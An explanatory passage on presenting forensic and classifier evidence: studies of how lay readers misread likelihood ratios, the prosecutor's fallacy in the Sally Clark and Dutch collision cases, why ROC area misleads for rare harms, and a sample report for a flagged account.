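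An explanation from the expert seems to help very little. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed people a video of an expert who reported an LR of 30 or 3,000. Leaving out people for whom the fallacy and the right answer coincided, 13% of those who heard an explanation committed the prosecutor's fallacy (31 of 232), against 17% of those who didn't (47 of 272). The difference could easily be chance. Only 3% of those who heard the explanation and 0.7% of those who didn't multiplied their prior odds by the stated LR. The explanation may have been partly at fault, because its first example began with even odds. In that case the posterior odds equal the LR, and people who commit the prosecutor's fallacy assume they always do.

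Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, compared LRs with counts of right and wrong decisions. Some of their 738 participants read an LR for a fingerprint. Others read how examiners had done in a test, for example that they had wrongly declared a match for 1 of 100 pairs from different people. Participants who read the counts made judgments that followed the strength of the evidence more closely. But the test results ranged from 50% correct, which is no better than guessing, to 99% correct. Those results correspond to LRs from 1 to 99, while the LRs shown to the other participants ranged from 5 to hundreds of thousands. The counts may have done better only because they included evidence that was obviously worthless. In a second experiment with 499 people, participants who received both kinds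 of information tended to discount the LR.

Readers also weigh evidence by how much they trust the method. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* surveyed 897 mock jurors and found that the odds of a guilty decision were about seven times as high for fingerprint comparison as for a new method of comparing voices. Some of this distrust may be reasonable, since a stated LR is too high if the test behind it left out problems such as stolen accounts.

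### Putting both rarities in the prior odds

Mackor and Prakken propose changing the hypotheses as well as the wording. Their two cases, the deaths of Sally Clark's sons and the Dutch couple's 56 collisions, both involve evidence so rare that every possible cause of it is rare too. People are then tempted to reject coincidence as too improbable without asking how improbable the alternative is.

At Clark's trial, a pediatrician put the chance of one unexplained natural death in such a family at about 1 in 8,500. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two deaths, although deaths in the same family may not be independent. In the collision case, the trial court relied partly on an insurers' study of a different driver. The reasoning in the study was that 15 collisions in nine years were so unlikely to be coincidence that they must have had another cause. Mackor and Prakken identify this reasoning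 as the prosecutor's fallacy.

Dawid's two analyses of the Clark case gave the same probability of guilt, but one put the rarity of coincidence in the LR and the other put it in the prior odds, beside the rarity of murder. Mackor and Prakken hypothesize that the second way misleads people less because it shows them the two rare causes side by side. For the collisions, each hypothesis would include all 56, so the court would compare how rarely drivers crash 56 times on purpose with how rarely they crash 56 times by accident. Experts often refuse to discuss prior odds, which they regard as the court's business. Mackor and Prakken reply that an expert who can estimate the rarity of coincidence for an LR can report it just as well as part of the prior odds.

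The account flag can be reported in both ways.

| | Rarity of a false flag in the LR | Both rarities in the prior odds |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | Malicious, or benign | Malicious and flagged, or benign and flagged |
| Prior odds | 1 to 99,999 | 80 to 1,000 |
| LR | 8,000 | 1 |
| Posterior odds | 1 to 12.5 | 1 to 12.5 |

The right-hand column shows that about one account in 125,000 is malicious and flagged, while about one in 10,000 is benign and flagged. It omits the 8,000, which readers could mistake for odds, and the 0.01%, which they could subtract from one, so the prosecutor's fallacy is harder to commit. But an LR of 1 normally means the evidence is worthless, which invites the defense attorney's fallacy. The column also doesn't show that the flag changed anything. The odds would look the same if the classifier flagged accounts at random on a service where one account in 13.5 was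 malicious. And if the base rate changes, someone has to recalculate the 80 but not the LR of 8,000.

Mackor and Prakken didn't test their hypothesis on readers. It has some indirect support from the students who were given the figure of 20,000 people with matching hair, because fewer of them committed the prosecutor's fallacy, though perhaps more committed the opposite one. A service could test the hypothesis directly by showing reviewers the same flagged account with one column or the other and asking how likely the holder is to be malicious. Until then, it is probably safest to give the counts from the right-hand column together with the base rate and the LR from the left.

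### Why the area under the curve is not enough

Developers often summarize a classifier with the area under its *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic curve), a figure that hides how well the classifier performs on rare harms. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, which is the score at which the classifier flags a case. Lowering the threshold produces more correct flags and more false ones. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for one that guesses. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious account scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

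The area under the ROC curve gives equal weight to every FPR from 0 to 100%. A service with ten million accounts may be able to use only thresholds with an FPR of 0.01% or less, because 0.01% already means 1,000 false flags. Those thresholds occupy one ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis, so they can add at most 0.0001 to the area.

Suppose the account classifier's TPR rises linearly to 80% at an FPR of 0.01%, then linearly to 100% at an FPR of 100%. Another classifier's TPR rises steadily to 100% at an FPR of 2%.

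| | Account classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 80.2% | 50% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.01% | 80% | 0.5% |
| LR at an FPR of 0.01% | 8,000 | 50 |
| PPV at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 | 7.4% | 0.05% |

The rival classifier has the larger area under the ROC curve but is nearly useless on this service. At a threshold that produces 1,000 false flags, it would probably catch none of the 100 malicious accounts. To catch all of them, it would have to flag 200,000 benign accounts. It would be the better choice only where an FPR of about 2% would be acceptable, as it might be if half of all accounts were malicious.

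The TPR at a stated low FPR, such as 0.01%, is more useful to publish. A single point can also make a classifier look better than it is, so developers should report two or three, or plot the curve with a logarithmic FPR axis, which gives the range around 0.01% as much room as the range around 1%. They also need to say how many benign cases they tested. With 20,000, an FPR of 0.01% means two false flags, so the threshold depends on a couple of unusual accounts. They should choose the threshold on one set of benign cases and measure the FPR on another, because the FPR on the first set will be 0.01% by construction.

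### A model report

A company could report the account flag as follows. The test results are invented but agree with the earlier figures.

> The classifier flagged this account, which raises the chance that its holder is using the service for a malicious purpose from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 13.5, or 7.4%. Most people with this flag are innocent. The classifier flagged 320 of 400 accounts that investigators had already confirmed as malicious (80%), though it may catch fewer people who use new methods. In a random sample of 1,000,000 accounts from this service, it flagged 108. Investigators found that 8 of these were malicious and 100 were benign, so it flags about one benign account in 10,000. Benign accounts include those of people whose work involves the same material. A flag is about 8,000 times as probable for a malicious account as for a benign one (95% interval: 6,500 to 9,800),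 but the probability that a flagged account is malicious also depends on how common malice is. Our best estimate is that 1 in 100,000 accounts is malicious, which would give 80 correct flags and 1,000 false ones among ten million accounts. If the share were 1 in 250,000, there would be 32 correct flags, and 3.1% of flagged accounts would be malicious. If it were 1 in 50,000, there would be 160 correct flags, and 13.8% would be malicious. The flag is much weaker evidence of malice for people who work in security or biology. The sample included 200 accounts registered to companies and laboratories in those fields, all benign, and the classifier flagged 60 of them, so a flag is only 2.7 times as probable for a malicious account as for one of these. These figures use no other evidence about this account and don't allow for the possibility that somebody other than the account holder wrote the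 messages.

The probability comes before the likelihood ratio because readers who see 8,000 first may mistake it for the odds of guilt. The chance before the flag appears next to the chance after it, so that a reader drawn to the 7.4% can also see how much the flag raised it. Three base rates are given because the random sample contained so few malicious accounts. Its eight correct flags are compatible with roughly half or twice as many malicious accounts on the service as estimated.

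The report leaves out verbal labels such as "strong support" because a hurried reader could take them to mean that malice is probable. It also leaves out the area under the ROC curve, because the company has already chosen a threshold and the reader needs to know only how the classifier performs at that threshold.
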